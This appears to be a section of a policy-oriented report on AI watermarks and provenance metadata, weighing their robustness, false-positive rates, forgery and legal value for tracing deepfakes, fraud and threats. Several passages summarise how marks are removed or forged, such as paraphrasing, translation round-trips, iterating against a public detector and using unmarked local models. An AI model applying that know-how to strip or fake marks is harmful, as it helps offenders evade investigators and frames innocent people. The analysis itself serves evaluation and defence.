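Measuring the total amount of AI content can help hold companies to account. Estimating how many sexual deepfakes circulate on X, and repeating the estimate after each change to Grok, would help show whether X is meeting its duties under the Digital Services Act. The regulator would not need to know who made the requests.

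Measuring totals can also help victims when the harm is spread across many people. If a streaming service divided its royalties strictly by streams, and AI tracks had 1–3% of streams, 85% of them fake, fraudsters would take roughly 1–2.5% of the money. No musician could trace their loss to a particular song, but all of them would benefit when the service stopped paying for fake streams.

Measuring the total amount of AI content does not help the woman in the fake sexual image, who needs the platform to take down one picture and someone to identify the person who made it. It would not have exposed Ervin Hoskins either, because almost 100 planted articles would barely change the AI share of American online news.

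Susser and colleagues offer measurement as a possible complement to individual investigations, and accept that a court with expert witnesses could weigh a single watermark properly. But the two uses favor different watermark designs. A provider that only wants totals can choose a fainter mark, which affects the writing less and can still be detected across millions of texts. A victim with one text would then have less evidence in court.

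## Do marks survive people who want to remove them?

Unlike someone measuring totals, someone tracing a single harmful item needs the mark on that item to survive, and the person who posted the item may have tried to remove the mark.

Fábrega and colleagues distinguish "honest" from "adversarial" robustness. A mark with honest robustness survives ordinary handling, such as compressing a photograph or tidying a paragraph, while one with adversarial robustness survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Labels for readers and estimates of the total amount of AI content mainly need honest robustness. Account tracing needs both, because the people investigators most want to find have the strongest reason to remove a mark. If a mark survived only ordinary handling, tracing could miss a fraudster who removed it but still expose a dissident who hadn't thought to.

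### Images and their metadata

The best image marks almost always survive ordinary handling. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark offered to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common kinds of change, covering colour, noise, image quality, overlays, geometry and combinations of these. With the false positive rate set at 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was at its most severe. Seven rival systems found about 66% to 91% in the random-strength test, although all of them detected almost every unaltered image.

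Designers can make a mark harder to remove by making it more visible, so these figures mean little without a check on image quality. Human raters looked for flaws in 1,000 images, with and without marks. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, while StegaStamp, which withstood noise and compression just as well, added the most.

The payload is more fragile than the mark. Under the harshest combinations of changes, the detector still found SynthID-O in 98% of images but read only 89% of the payload's bits correctly. An investigator might therefore learn which company's system made a badly degraded image, but not which account requested it.

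Google ran this test itself, on a version that differs from the one in its products. Gowal and colleagues also claim much less about deliberate removal. They say perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

Signed metadata can be lost by accident, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Anthropic acknowledges this for Claude's files but doesn't say how often it happens. The European Commission's Code partly addresses the problem. IPTC quotes a measure under which signatories keep existing metadata, where feasible, when their systems transform a marked file. They must also forbid users from intentionally removing metadata. This ban gives a provider grounds to close an account, but it is unlikely to deter someone already using the service to commit fraud.

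### Speech and music

Audio marks generally survive older kinds of compression. *DuraMark* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, found that its own watermark and three established ones withstood MP3 compression, filtering and background noise. The established marks did much worse with neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress and reconstruct a recording, while DuraMark's detection rate stayed above 95%.

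Audio now routinely passes through neural codecs and noise-removal software when people store or send it, according to Chernin and Fetaya's *CRAW* (2026). A scammer's voice message could therefore lose its watermark even if the scammer did not try to remove it. Training a watermark to survive one codec does not guarantee that it will survive another, but *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports promising results on unfamiliar codecs after training with two efficient recent ones together.

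In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of audio watermarks. They tested nine watermarks on speech and music against 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings, using more than 200,000 marked recordings. None survived every test. None of the watermarks' designers had claimed that their mark would survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, which is how a voice message might well reach a journalist.

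That standard is strict, since a watermark can fail in one of the 109 settings and still be useful. The result means that no one can promise these marks will always survive, but it does not show how often a typical recording loses its mark.

### Text

In SynthID-Text, a token's score depends on the token itself and the four before it, so changing one token spoils up to five scores. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens at random, only about 59% of positions (0.9⁵) keep their original scores. The strength of a match grows with the square root of the text's length, so the edited text would have to be about 2.9 times as long as the original to give an equally strong match.

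A scheme with one fixed list of favoured words avoids this, because each edit affects only the word that changes. But outsiders can more easily work out a list that never changes, which would help them forge the mark.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ten text watermarks in *Watermark under Fire*. The table shows four of them, tested on conclusions that Qwen2.5-14B wrote for academic papers, with a false positive rate of 1%.

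| Watermark | Unaltered | Some synonyms replaced | Heavy paraphrase | Translated into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured words, list changes with each token | 99.3% | 88.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| SynthID-Text, open version | 99.8% | 91.9% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Favoured words, one fixed list | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Pattern tied to each word's position | 99.9% | 99.1% | 73.8% | 97.8% |

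These scores are out of date because both the watermarks and the software that rewrites text have changed. They still show that design matters, since the last two schemes survived translation in more than 90% of cases, while the first two usually did not. More recent figures for a deployed watermark, OpenAI's textGrain, are no better than the weaker results. Rijo reported tests in which detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

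Paraphrasing removed nearly all detectable watermarks in a recent study by Tamim and Khan (2026), *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*. They had a small model paraphrase texts marked with one of three schemes, and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning. Among texts whose mark was detected before paraphrasing, the detector missed it in every paraphrase for two of the schemes, and in 58 of 59 for an open version of SynthID-Text.

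Tamim and Khan's results are weak evidence about good watermarks. They started with 30 texts per scheme, and their detectors missed 70% to 83% of them before any changes were made. The 59 SynthID paraphrases came from only six texts. The fixed-list scheme lost its mark in all 41 of their paraphrases, yet it survived heavy paraphrasing 87.7% of the time in Liang's benchmark. Part of the difference is probably because Tamim and Khan used a stricter threshold for that scheme and a much smaller model, which left the marks weak even before paraphrasing.

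Tamim and Khan also imagine a defence lawyer who paraphrases a marked text in court and shows that the watermark is gone. They conclude that the prosecution's evidence has "evaporated", but the demonstration shows only that the detector can miss altered AI text. The case against the original text depends on how often the detector flags text that was never marked, which the paraphrase doesn't test.

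### A proof about determined removal

Better engineering might seem able to fix these failures. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under two assumptions it cannot. They call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly damaging the content. A "weak" watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as a limited number of edited words. The proof concerns strong watermarks and assumes that:

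1. The person removing the mark can judge whether a new answer is as good as the original.
2. The person can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a practical number of such changes can lead from one good answer to any other.

An efficient method therefore exists for turning a marked answer into an unmarked one of at least equal quality. The person using it doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the provider uses. If ε is the false positive rate, the basic version of the theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, which is 49.5% when ε is 1%. The factor of a half appears because this version makes its assumptions only about answers of at least median quality. If they also hold for weaker answers, the success rate approaches 1 − ε, or 99% in the same example.

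Suppose a request has a million good answers, and the detector is allowed to flag only 1% of answers that have nothing to do with the key. On average, about 10,000 of the million then count as marked, and the provider's model picks its answer from those. Someone who arrives at a good answer without being influenced by the key has a 99% chance of getting an unmarked one. The provider could count more answers as marked, but its detector would then flag more innocent people's work.

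The new answer can differ in meaning from the old one. For example, a student who wants to cheat can use any essay that would earn the same grade. The theorem applies less strongly when only a few answers are acceptable, but it is also harder to embed a watermark in those cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks, using passages of about 200 tokens from Llama-2-7B. For the original favoured-word scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the original texts only slightly. Zhang and colleagues counted this as a success because 1.6 is just below the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, though some individual texts probably remained above the threshold because the average was so close to it. Most would have escaped detection at the stricter threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

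### Why removal is harder in practice

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found that neither held well. To test whether changes lead away from the starting point, they gave language models a heavily altered text and two possible originals. In all 4,555 tests, the models identified the true original, with help from a stronger model where necessary, even when the text had been changed hundreds of times.

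The assumption about judging quality also did poorly when tested. The researchers asked people to compare altered texts with the originals, then checked whether AI judges agreed with them. The best judge scored 77.4% on a measure that penalizes both approving damaged text and rejecting good text. Such errors build up over a long series of changes.

They then tried seven ways of removing three watermarks from texts by Llama-3.1-70B. On average, 26.1% of attempts brought the score down to the normal range for unmarked text. Ten volunteers reviewed up to 20 successes for each combination of method and watermark, and judged about 60% of them to be worse than before. Counting only texts that kept their quality, the average success rate was 10.5%.

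These results make the theorem matter less in practice, though by less than the average suggests. The successful removals show that a text can lose its watermark and still be recognisable as a version of its original. An evader would also choose the best method rather than an average one, and the most successful combination removed the watermark without loss of quality in about 49% of cases. People can also review their own results and try again. The AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues expected both of the theorem's assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved.

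The loss in quality also depends on the kind of text. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports from preliminary tests that paraphrasing often damaged translations, which have few acceptable wordings. A fraudster posing as a bank would probably have more reason than a propagandist to care about awkward sentences.

If an evader rewrites a text with another company's AI, that company may add its own watermark. An investigator could then still learn that AI was involved, but the mark would lead to the company that rewrote the text, not the one whose model first produced it. Someone with a capable downloaded model can avoid this by using it to rewrite the text without a watermark.

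### How many offenders try?

Even a mark that anyone could remove would be useful if few offenders bothered. Suppose a share s of marks survives ordinary handling, a share a of offenders try to remove them, and a share r of those attempts succeed. The share of offenders' content that still carries a detectable mark is then

s × (1 − a × r)

If 90% of marks survive handling, 20% of offenders try to remove them and half of those who try succeed, 81% of the content remains detectable. If 80% try and 90% of those succeed, the figure is 25%. Laboratory tests can estimate how often marks survive handling and how often removal works, but not how often real offenders try, and none of the removal studies described here measured that.

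Some offenders leave marks in place. A commercial influence operation published a portrait of an invented columnist, Ervin Hoskins, which OpenAI's public tool recognised. Many of the people who used Grok to undress women in images made their requests openly on X, so hiding which tool they had used would have been pointless.

We cannot estimate the missing percentage from cases like these, because investigators are more likely to solve and publicise a case in which a mark survived, and offenders who removed theirs may never be counted. Text watermarks are also recent. Google has used them since 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI only since 2026, and more people may learn to remove them once they start to lead to arrests or expulsions.

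### What a missing mark means

A missing mark cannot clear anyone of using AI, because the mark may not have survived changes to the text. Suppose an editor thinks a text is equally likely to have come from a person or from a model with the open version of SynthID-Text, and the detector finds no mark. If nobody has altered the text, the detection rate in Liang's benchmark implies only a 0.2% chance that the model wrote it. If someone has translated it into French and back, the chance is about 44%. The editor usually doesn't know whether the text has been altered.

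The calculation also leaves out every other AI system that might have produced the text. A negative result is informative only when the checker knows which system would have produced the item and what has happened to the item since. A company testing its own marking knows both, but a newspaper with an anonymous submission does not.

### Who benefits from a public detector

A public detector lets a victim or a local reporter check an item without asking a company for help, but it also lets an evader check whether an attempt to remove the mark has worked. Harel-Canada and colleagues estimated how much this helps evaders by using the lowest score each text reached during an attempt, which an evader could find only by running a detector along the way. The success rate was 36.4%, compared with 26.1% when the evader stopped after a fixed number of changes. Both figures are from before the volunteers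 checked quality.

Keeping the detector secret therefore helps but does not solve the problem. About a quarter of the attempts succeeded without any feedback, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies even when the detector is private.

Companies have given the public more access to detectors. According to Fábrega and colleagues, Amazon was the only one of three companies using imperceptible watermarks in September 2025 to offer a public detector. OpenAI now has a public image checker. The Code's distinction between public detectors for images and restricted ones for text is sensible on the evidence. The best image marks can withstand a good deal of handling, while text marks are already weak and would suffer more from repeated testing.

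Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly people can query a detector. This barely affects an honest user with one suspicious picture, but slows down anyone who needs hundreds of checks. Under the Code, journalists, researchers, police and some others must get unlimited use, so a provider can limit only the rest of the public. The provider could also give the public a plain yes or no and reserve exact scores for experts, because a score shows someone trying to remove a mark whether each change is helping.

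### How the evidence compares with the law

By Google's figures, the best image watermarks come close to meeting the Code's requirement that marks survive ordinary handling. Text watermarks don't reliably meet it. The Code counts paraphrasing as ordinary handling, and heavy paraphrasing halved the detection rate of two leading designs in Liang's benchmark.

Free-form text is also exempt from the Code's second layer of marking, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so the content that loses its watermark most easily has no second mark as a backup. Providers can still argue that they comply, because the AI Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible.

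California's SB 942 seems stricter because it requires a disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as quoted by Tamim and Khan. If the assumptions of Zhang and colleagues hold, no provider can make a disclosure permanent. Making one extraordinarily difficult to remove is more realistic for images, which the law covers, than for text, which it does not.

OpenAI's change of policy shows that whether a removable mark is worth using depends on its purpose. The company developed an earlier text watermark but chose not to release it. According to Fábrega and colleagues, its stated reasons included ease of removal, false positives and stigma for non-native speakers who use AI legitimately. OpenAI is now introducing textGrain in the European Union, where the law requires a mark even if a determined person can remove it.

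### Tests that could narrow the disagreement

Researchers need shared benchmarks that test every watermark on the same texts, lengths and changes, at the same false positive rate. The choice of model also matters. Tamim and Khan point out that in Liang and colleagues' results, the favoured-word scheme was detected 85.8% of the time with one model and 33.4% with another under the same attack.

A benchmark also has to alter unmarked content. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) warns that a threshold set on ordinary English text may not keep its false positive rate after someone paraphrases or translates the text. Tamim and Khan may have found an example when their SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%). Gowal and colleagues avoided this problem by setting one threshold across altered images. People should also judge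 the quality of the altered items, since an evader has little use for content that the removal has ruined.

Independent testers need access to the marks that companies use. Google published results for its partner version, and Tamim and Khan tested an open version of SynthID-Text. Fábrega and colleagues say it is unclear how closely the code released by Google and Meta matches the systems those companies deploy. A provider could give testers marked output and a detector without revealing its key, and let them publish survival and removal rates.

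Data on offenders would have to come from cases that investigators solved without relying on the mark, since other cases would leave out successful removals. When a provider bans an account for fraud or propaganda, its records may show what the account generated. The provider could look for published copies, run its detector on them and report how many still carried the mark. Comparing each copy with the original would help show whether a missing mark was lost in ordinary editing or removed deliberately.

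## Can a match accuse the wrong person?

A match can implicate an innocent person in several ways. A detector may match unmarked text by chance, or someone may have forged the mark. The mark may also be genuine but come from a translation that nobody had forbidden. Even when an investigator is right about the text, they may blame the wrong person for it. Lowering the false positive rate reduces only the chance matches.

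### How many matches are false

Suppose a detector checks one million texts and finds 90% of the marked ones. The table shows how many of its matches are wrong.

| Marked texts in the million | False positive rate | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | about 10% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | about 92% |
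| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 1 in a million | 90 | 1 | about 1% |

When only one text in 10,000 is marked, even a small error rate produces more false matches than correct ones. If a newspaper ran the 0.1% detector on all its letters and accused everyone whose letter matched, about 11 in 12 accusations would be wrong.

A match is much more likely to be correct if there was already a reason for suspicion. This detector is 900 times as likely to match a marked text as an unmarked one (90% divided by 0.1%), so a match multiplies the odds of a mark by 900. If an editor has other evidence against a columnist and puts the chance of a mark at one in five, or odds of 1 to 4, a match raises the odds to 225 to 1, a chance of 99.6%. For a random letter from the pile, the chance after a match is about 8%.

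The one-in-a-million detector would wrongly flag fewer texts, but it needs longer texts to keep its detection rate at 90%. In the earlier example, where 65% of the words in marked text are favoured words, a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate needs about 210 tokens to find 90% of marked texts. The one-in-a-million detector needs about 400, so it would miss many shorter texts.

### Does the promised rate hold on real text?

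A provider can easily calculate a false positive rate of one in a million, but confirming it takes millions of unmarked texts. *TANGO* (2026), which describes a watermark for language models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, found no matches among 500 unmarked texts. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the false positive rate is below 0.74%, or 7,400 false matches per million texts. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3.7 million unmarked texts with no matches.

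*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a text watermark from Meta, reports a much larger test, in which the detector was run on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The measured false positive rate never exceeded the predicted one, and the two agreed closely down to about one in 10,000. At that rate, a million passages produce about 100 false matches, enough to measure the rate reliably. At one in a million, only one false match would be expected, so the test provides little evidence about rates that low. Wikipedia is also edited prose, and the false positive rate may be different for a student essay or an angry letter.

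SynthID-Text can use two kinds of detector. One compares a text's score with the score expected by chance. The other is trained on examples to estimate the probability that a text is watermarked. Sander and colleagues avoided the trained detector because it does not provide a controlled false positive rate and its estimates depend on its training examples.

A trained detector's probability can mislead an accuser. Suppose a detector learned from equal numbers of watermarked and unmarked texts and gives an essay a 99% probability of being watermarked. Even if that figure is accurate for a collection in which half the texts are watermarked, the chance that the essay is watermarked is only about 1% if it comes from a collection in which one text in 10,000 is.

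Error rates can also differ between keys. A provider that uses one key for years would keep making the same mistakes if that key happened to match certain innocent texts. *DenMark* (2026) measured how false positive rates varied across 100 randomly chosen keys, with a target rate of 1%. The average was 0.61% for one model and 0.63% for another, and no key exceeded 0.98%. Testing a text against many keys is a separate problem because each extra key adds another chance of a false match, as *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) finds.

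When designers set a threshold from sample texts, it depends partly on which texts they happened to pick. *Watermarking* (2026) simulated 60 such calibrations, each with 500 marked and 500 unmarked examples and a target of 1% false matches. The actual rates had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, so a provider aiming for 1% could easily end up with 1.5%.

The detector in the same paper can decline to give a verdict. When the simulation replaced 40% of a marked text, the share of texts the detector reported as marked fell from 87.7% to 3.3%. The share it wrongly reported as unmarked stayed within the 10% limit, so most of the altered texts received no verdict. The option to give no verdict would be useful in a school, where a teacher might otherwise treat a borderline score as an accusation.

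### Repeated and quoted text

As with the article that keeps repeating "Barack Obama", a repeated phrase can make a detector count one coin toss several times.

Suppose every word pair in a 200-token text occurs exactly twice, and each token has a 50% chance of being favoured. The text is then equivalent to 100 independent coin tosses, each counted twice. The average is still 100 favoured tokens, but the standard deviation is 10 instead of 7.07. If a detector treats the repeated pairs as independent, a text whose correct z-score is 2.83 will get a score of 4. The false positive rate will then appear to be about one in 32,000 when it is actually about one in 430.

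Ordinary text repeats itself less than this, but the effect is measurable. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) found that about 15–20% of the data in its experiments was repeated, which increased false positives when the detector counted every occurrence. *ByteMark* (2026) tested a watermark on human writing at a threshold that should flag 2.28% of texts. The rate was close to that for most collections but reached 5.1% for Chinese and 4.0% for German, where repeated combinations were more common.

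Strict thresholds make the problem worse. At a threshold that should flag 0.135% of texts, *ByteMark*'s detector flagged 0.63% of the German ones, nearly five times as many. Counting each repeated combination only once reduced the rate to 0.08%. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that this correction largely fixes the error, and it does little harm to detection because the remaining text usually carries enough of the mark. An accused person should ask whether the detector counts repeated combinations more than once.

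Removing repeats within a text does not prevent false matches caused by passages that many people quote. If a standard paragraph in landlords' letters happens to score highly under a provider's key, every letter containing it becomes more likely to match. False matches would then be concentrated among landlords. Running the detector again on the same letter would give the same result, so a second match with the same key adds no evidence.

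A person can also trigger a match by quoting watermarked text. A journalist who reprints a long answer from Claude copies its watermark into an article they otherwise wrote themselves. Sander and colleagues' detector can find 400 marked tokens in a document of 12,000, whereas scoring the whole document stopped giving a significant result once it was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Their detector could therefore implicate the journalist, but it also shows which passage caused the match, so the journalist can point to the quotation marks.

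### Forged marks

A false positive rate measures only how often a detector flags writing by people who are not trying to imitate the mark. Someone could also deliberately put a company's mark on content its system never produced, perhaps to embarrass the company or discredit a genuine recording.

According to Susser and colleagues, most current AI watermarks use the same key to add and detect the mark, so anyone with the detector's key could also produce marked content. This is a good reason for companies to run detectors on their own servers. Forgery is also a practical concern for images. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites demonstrations in which researchers transferred marks between images using open-source watermarking tools.

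*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), lists false attribution among the main threats to signed metadata, watermarks and stored hashes. The researchers expect attackers as capable as a national government to defeat all three, even when these use the best available technology.

None of this shows how often people forge marks to frame someone. But even a small number of forgeries would limit how much a stricter threshold can reduce the risk of accusing the wrong person. If one match in 1,000 is forged, reducing chance matches from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes that risk. A strong score doesn't rule out forgery either, because a forged mark can be as strong as a real one.

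### Watermarks that are hard to forge

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) proposes a cryptographic defence against forgery. The usual guarantee against false positives, soundness, covers only text written independently of the watermark key. A forger may have seen thousands of marked texts or had access to a detector, so soundness does not cover forged text.

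An ordinary digital signature would stop the forger, but changing a single comma would invalidate it, and a watermark has to survive light editing. Lin and colleagues therefore designed a "robust" signature that stays valid for texts close to one the provider signed. It uses a special hash from which software can tell whether two texts are similar. The provider hashes its model's text, signs the hash with a private key, and hides the signature data in the model's choice of words.

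Some watermarks are unforgeable, meaning that nobody with realistic computing power can create a text that passes the check unless it closely resembles something the marked model gave them. In one version, this holds even if the forger has the key used for checking. A provider could then publish that key, and a small newspaper could test a suspicious column without gaining the ability to forge the watermark.

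The scheme can also recover the model's original passage from an edited copy. A teacher could compare that passage with a student's essay to see how much the student had changed. Lin and colleagues include this feature partly because no single measure of similarity can decide every case fairly.

The guarantee covers only substitutions, where someone replaces parts of the text without adding or removing anything. A forger cannot easily frame an innocent writer, but a guilty writer can still remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text, which the guarantee does not cover. Susser and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that watermarks anyone can check are unlikely to be very robust.

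Signatures also take up space. A common modern signature has 512 bits, whereas Park and colleagues' text watermark carried 32 bits in 200 tokens. At that density, the signature alone would need 3,200 tokens, or roughly 2,400 words. More efficient methods may need less text, but a 30-word threat probably couldn't carry an unforgeable mark.

### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

An image can carry both a valid signed record that lists only human editing and a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. Nemecek and colleagues produced 500 such images without breaking any cryptography. They submitted one to a public C2PA checker, which showed it as edited by a person and did not mention AI, because it does not look for watermarks. Its only warning was that the researchers' certificate came from an unrecognised issuer.

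They then tested a simple remedy of reading both signals and flagging any contradiction. This method correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including images with contradictory signals that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot.

The perfect score is less reassuring for someone accused of passing off AI images as their own. All 3,500 images started as AI-generated pictures, so the experiment included no genuine photographs with a false or forged watermark. The test shows that software can find a contradiction between the two signals, but not that it can tell which one is wrong. An honest photographer might have used an AI tool to remove a lamp post, or built a collage from a picture a client supplied. An investigator who finds a contradiction should ask for the original files before deciding that anyone lied.

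Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and stored hashes. Only 20 gave high confidence that a file was the one its provider had signed. In some of these, the signed record is still attached and matches the file. In the rest, the watermark leads to a stored copy of the record that matches the file exactly. A watermark on an image that has changed since signing does not give that confidence.

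Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the weaker ones for forensic investigators. This would prevent some false accusations but also withhold leads from ordinary people, including the woman trying to trace a fake sexual image. A checker could instead show everyone the weaker results with a clear explanation, though Young and colleagues worry that people would trust those results too much.

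### Honest work with a genuine mark

A detector that makes no errors could still lead to wrongful accusations. Suppose a university allows students to use AI to translate their essays but not to write them. Claude has written 60 essays and translated 40 others. A perfect detector matches all 100 to Claude, and if the university accuses every student whose essay matched, 40 of the accusations are wrong.

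Most of those 40 students would be writing in a second language. Anthropic acknowledges that a translation carries the watermark too, so better statistics cannot help them. The university needs to know what each student contributed, and drafts, notes or a conversation about the essay are better evidence of that.

The philosopher Brian Earp and three colleagues make a similar argument about academic publishing. In *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp, 2026), they write that even perfect detection might correlate poorly with how much of the thinking a person did. A watermark would appear in the paper of a researcher who developed a theory over ten years and let Claude write it up, but not in the paper of someone who typed out a borrowed idea by hand. When Anthropic announced its watermark, South African AI experts warned that it could lead to false claims about authorship, according to *Claude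 AI watermarking is not definitive evidence, say SA experts* (Malinga, 2026).

Genuine photographs have the same problem. Susser and colleagues recount that Meta changed its labelling policy in 2024 after users complained about labels that suggested AI had made the whole picture, when they had only retouched a real photograph with AI tools. Young and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this confusion to discredit a real image. They want checkers to show which part of a picture changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible. A viewer could then see, for example, that AI had removed a lamp post but had not changed the people.

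### The right match and the wrong person

Even when a model wrote the text and the text broke the rules, the person whose name is on it may not be responsible. A press officer may send out a statement that an agency, against instructions, wrote with ChatGPT. One author of a joint paper may use AI without telling the others. Account tracing can also identify the wrong person when someone has stolen or shared the account.

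Without account tracing, investigators may look for suspects who use the chatbot that the watermark identifies. Suppose an anonymous threat carries Claude's watermark, 10,000 people could plausibly have sent it, and 5% of them use Claude. If the sender used their own account, the match narrows the field to 500 people. Each of them is now 20 times as likely to be the sender as before, but without other evidence the chance is still only one in 500. If a prosecutor told a jury that the watermark was 99.9% reliable, that figure would describe the link between the threat and Claude, not the link between the threat and the defendant.

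### The record of style-based detectors

Institutions that act on a score from a style-based detector can accuse the wrong person. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes writers who say editors falsely accused them after using such tools. The writers wondered what in their work had triggered the result and worried about losing their reputations or jobs before they could prove the software wrong.

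*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025), a research review, lists high false positive rates for non-native English writers among the main weaknesses of current detectors. These writers cannot easily change the habits that trigger a match.

A watermark should be fairer in this respect because its pattern depends on a secret key, not on the writer's background. *ByteMark*'s Chinese and German results show that this advantage depends on handling repetition properly. A learner with a small vocabulary may repeat more phrases, so a careless detector could flag learners more often. Susser and colleagues also warn of possible bias and call for studies of which writers get false positives. Those studies should count honest translations separately, since even a perfect detector could flag them and harm the same people.

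Susser and colleagues report that arXiv has begun to ban authors whose papers cite works that do not exist, a common error in AI-written text. They object that arXiv is using these references to judge individual papers, and note that this evidence will disappear as models improve. But the rule has an advantage over a watermark match, because authors are responsible for checking their references whoever wrote them, so arXiv can prove the fault without proving that AI was involved.

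### What a match can justify

A match is enough for a lead even when it is probably wrong. If a match has an 8% chance of being right, an editor can ask the writer about the letter but should not tell anyone else the result, because the writer's reputation could suffer if it became public.

A platform needs stronger grounds to remove content, and how strong depends on the rule it is enforcing. Fake sexual images should come down whether or not they carry a watermark, since the harm does not depend on which tool made them. If the rule concerns unlabelled AI content, a watermark match could justify a label or a temporary removal with a quick appeal. Permanently removing footage of a war crime because of a watermark alone would risk erasing genuine evidence, since the mark could be forged or come from a minor AI edit.

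Many institutions base a disciplinary finding on whether misconduct is more likely than not. Suppose 5% of essays at a university are watermarked, and its detector has the 90% detection rate and 0.1% false positive rate used above. An essay that matches has about a 98% chance of being watermarked. But if 40% of watermarked essays are permitted translations, the chance of misconduct is about 59%. That barely meets the standard and is a poor basis for expelling anyone. The university should also look at drafts and let the student explain the essay.

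A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the act, usually with a particular intention. A watermark could support such a case if the police already had a suspect, the provider's records linked the text to the suspect's account, and evidence from a device showed who was using the account. The watermark would be much weaker evidence if the police found the suspect by searching for matches, because a search of 50 million unmarked texts would produce about 50 false matches even at a false positive rate of one in a million.

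A court would first have to decide whether to admit the watermark as evidence. In American federal courts, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) govern expert evidence. As Mikros explains, judges consider whether a method can be tested and has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use and how widely specialists accept it. Mikros doubts that current ways of detecting AI text, including watermarks, meet these requirements.

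Watermark evidence has a better chance in court than evidence from style-based detectors because a watermark's designers can calculate its error rate. But a low error rate on Wikipedia text does not establish the rate for threatening letters, and the defence's own expert would need access to the detector to test it.

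## What happens when anyone can run the model?

A court can ask OpenAI or Google to explain its detector and search its records, because the company ran the model that wrote the text. If the sender of a threatening letter used an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be no company to ask.

The text watermarks described earlier change how software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Google controls that step when a model runs on its servers. Someone who downloads a model controls it themselves, and *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can pick words in the ordinary way. They may do so without meaning to avoid the watermark, since the software they use to run the model may never have included one.

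Signed metadata has a similar problem. A company can't safely give its private signing key to everyone who downloads its software, because anyone could then sign files in its name. The European Commission's Code therefore relaxes its rules on protecting keys for systems that run locally. A home user also needs no account, so there are no log-in times, payment details or stored prompts for the police to request.

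### Putting the mark in the weights

A developer who wants a downloaded model to mark its output has to change the model itself. One way is to train it to imitate a watermarked version of itself. At each position in a training text, the software calculates the probabilities the favoured-word watermark would produce and adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities come close to them. The model learns which words to favour after which others. It then writes marked text without any extra software, and the original detector still works.

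*GaussMark* (2025) requires no training. The developer adds a small random number to each weight in one part of the model and keeps those numbers as the key. To check a text, the detector works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. If the changed model wrote the text, the gradient tends to line up with the key. The test statistic is

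Z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖)

where ε is the list of added numbers, σ is their standard deviation and g is the gradient. Suppose there were only two weights, the added numbers were 1.5σ and 2σ, and the gradient pointed along (0.6, 0.8). Z would be 1.5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8, or 2.5. For text that has nothing to do with the key, Z follows the bell curve exactly when averaged over possible keys, so only about 1% of such texts score above 2.33. Repeated phrases don't disturb this calculation as they do a count of favoured words. The drawback is that the detector has to run the model, which takes much more computing than counting words.

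*OpenStamp* (2026) changes the model's last layer, which gives every possible next word a score. The developer keeps an unmarked copy of the model and compares the chances the two versions give each word in a text. If the marked model gives a word a 30% chance and the unmarked one gives it 20%, the word is 1.5 times as likely under the marked model. The detector multiplies these ratios across the whole text. For text from the unmarked model, the combined ratio averages 1, so at most 1% of such texts can reach 100. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard set out this guarantee in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (2026), but it doesn't cover text that a person wrote, which is what an innocent suspect would care about.

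In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published Stable Signature, a method for watermarking generated images. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. Stable Signature retrains the decoder so that every picture it produces carries a hidden signature. This works only if the user keeps that decoder unchanged, and later research showed that further training can remove the signature.

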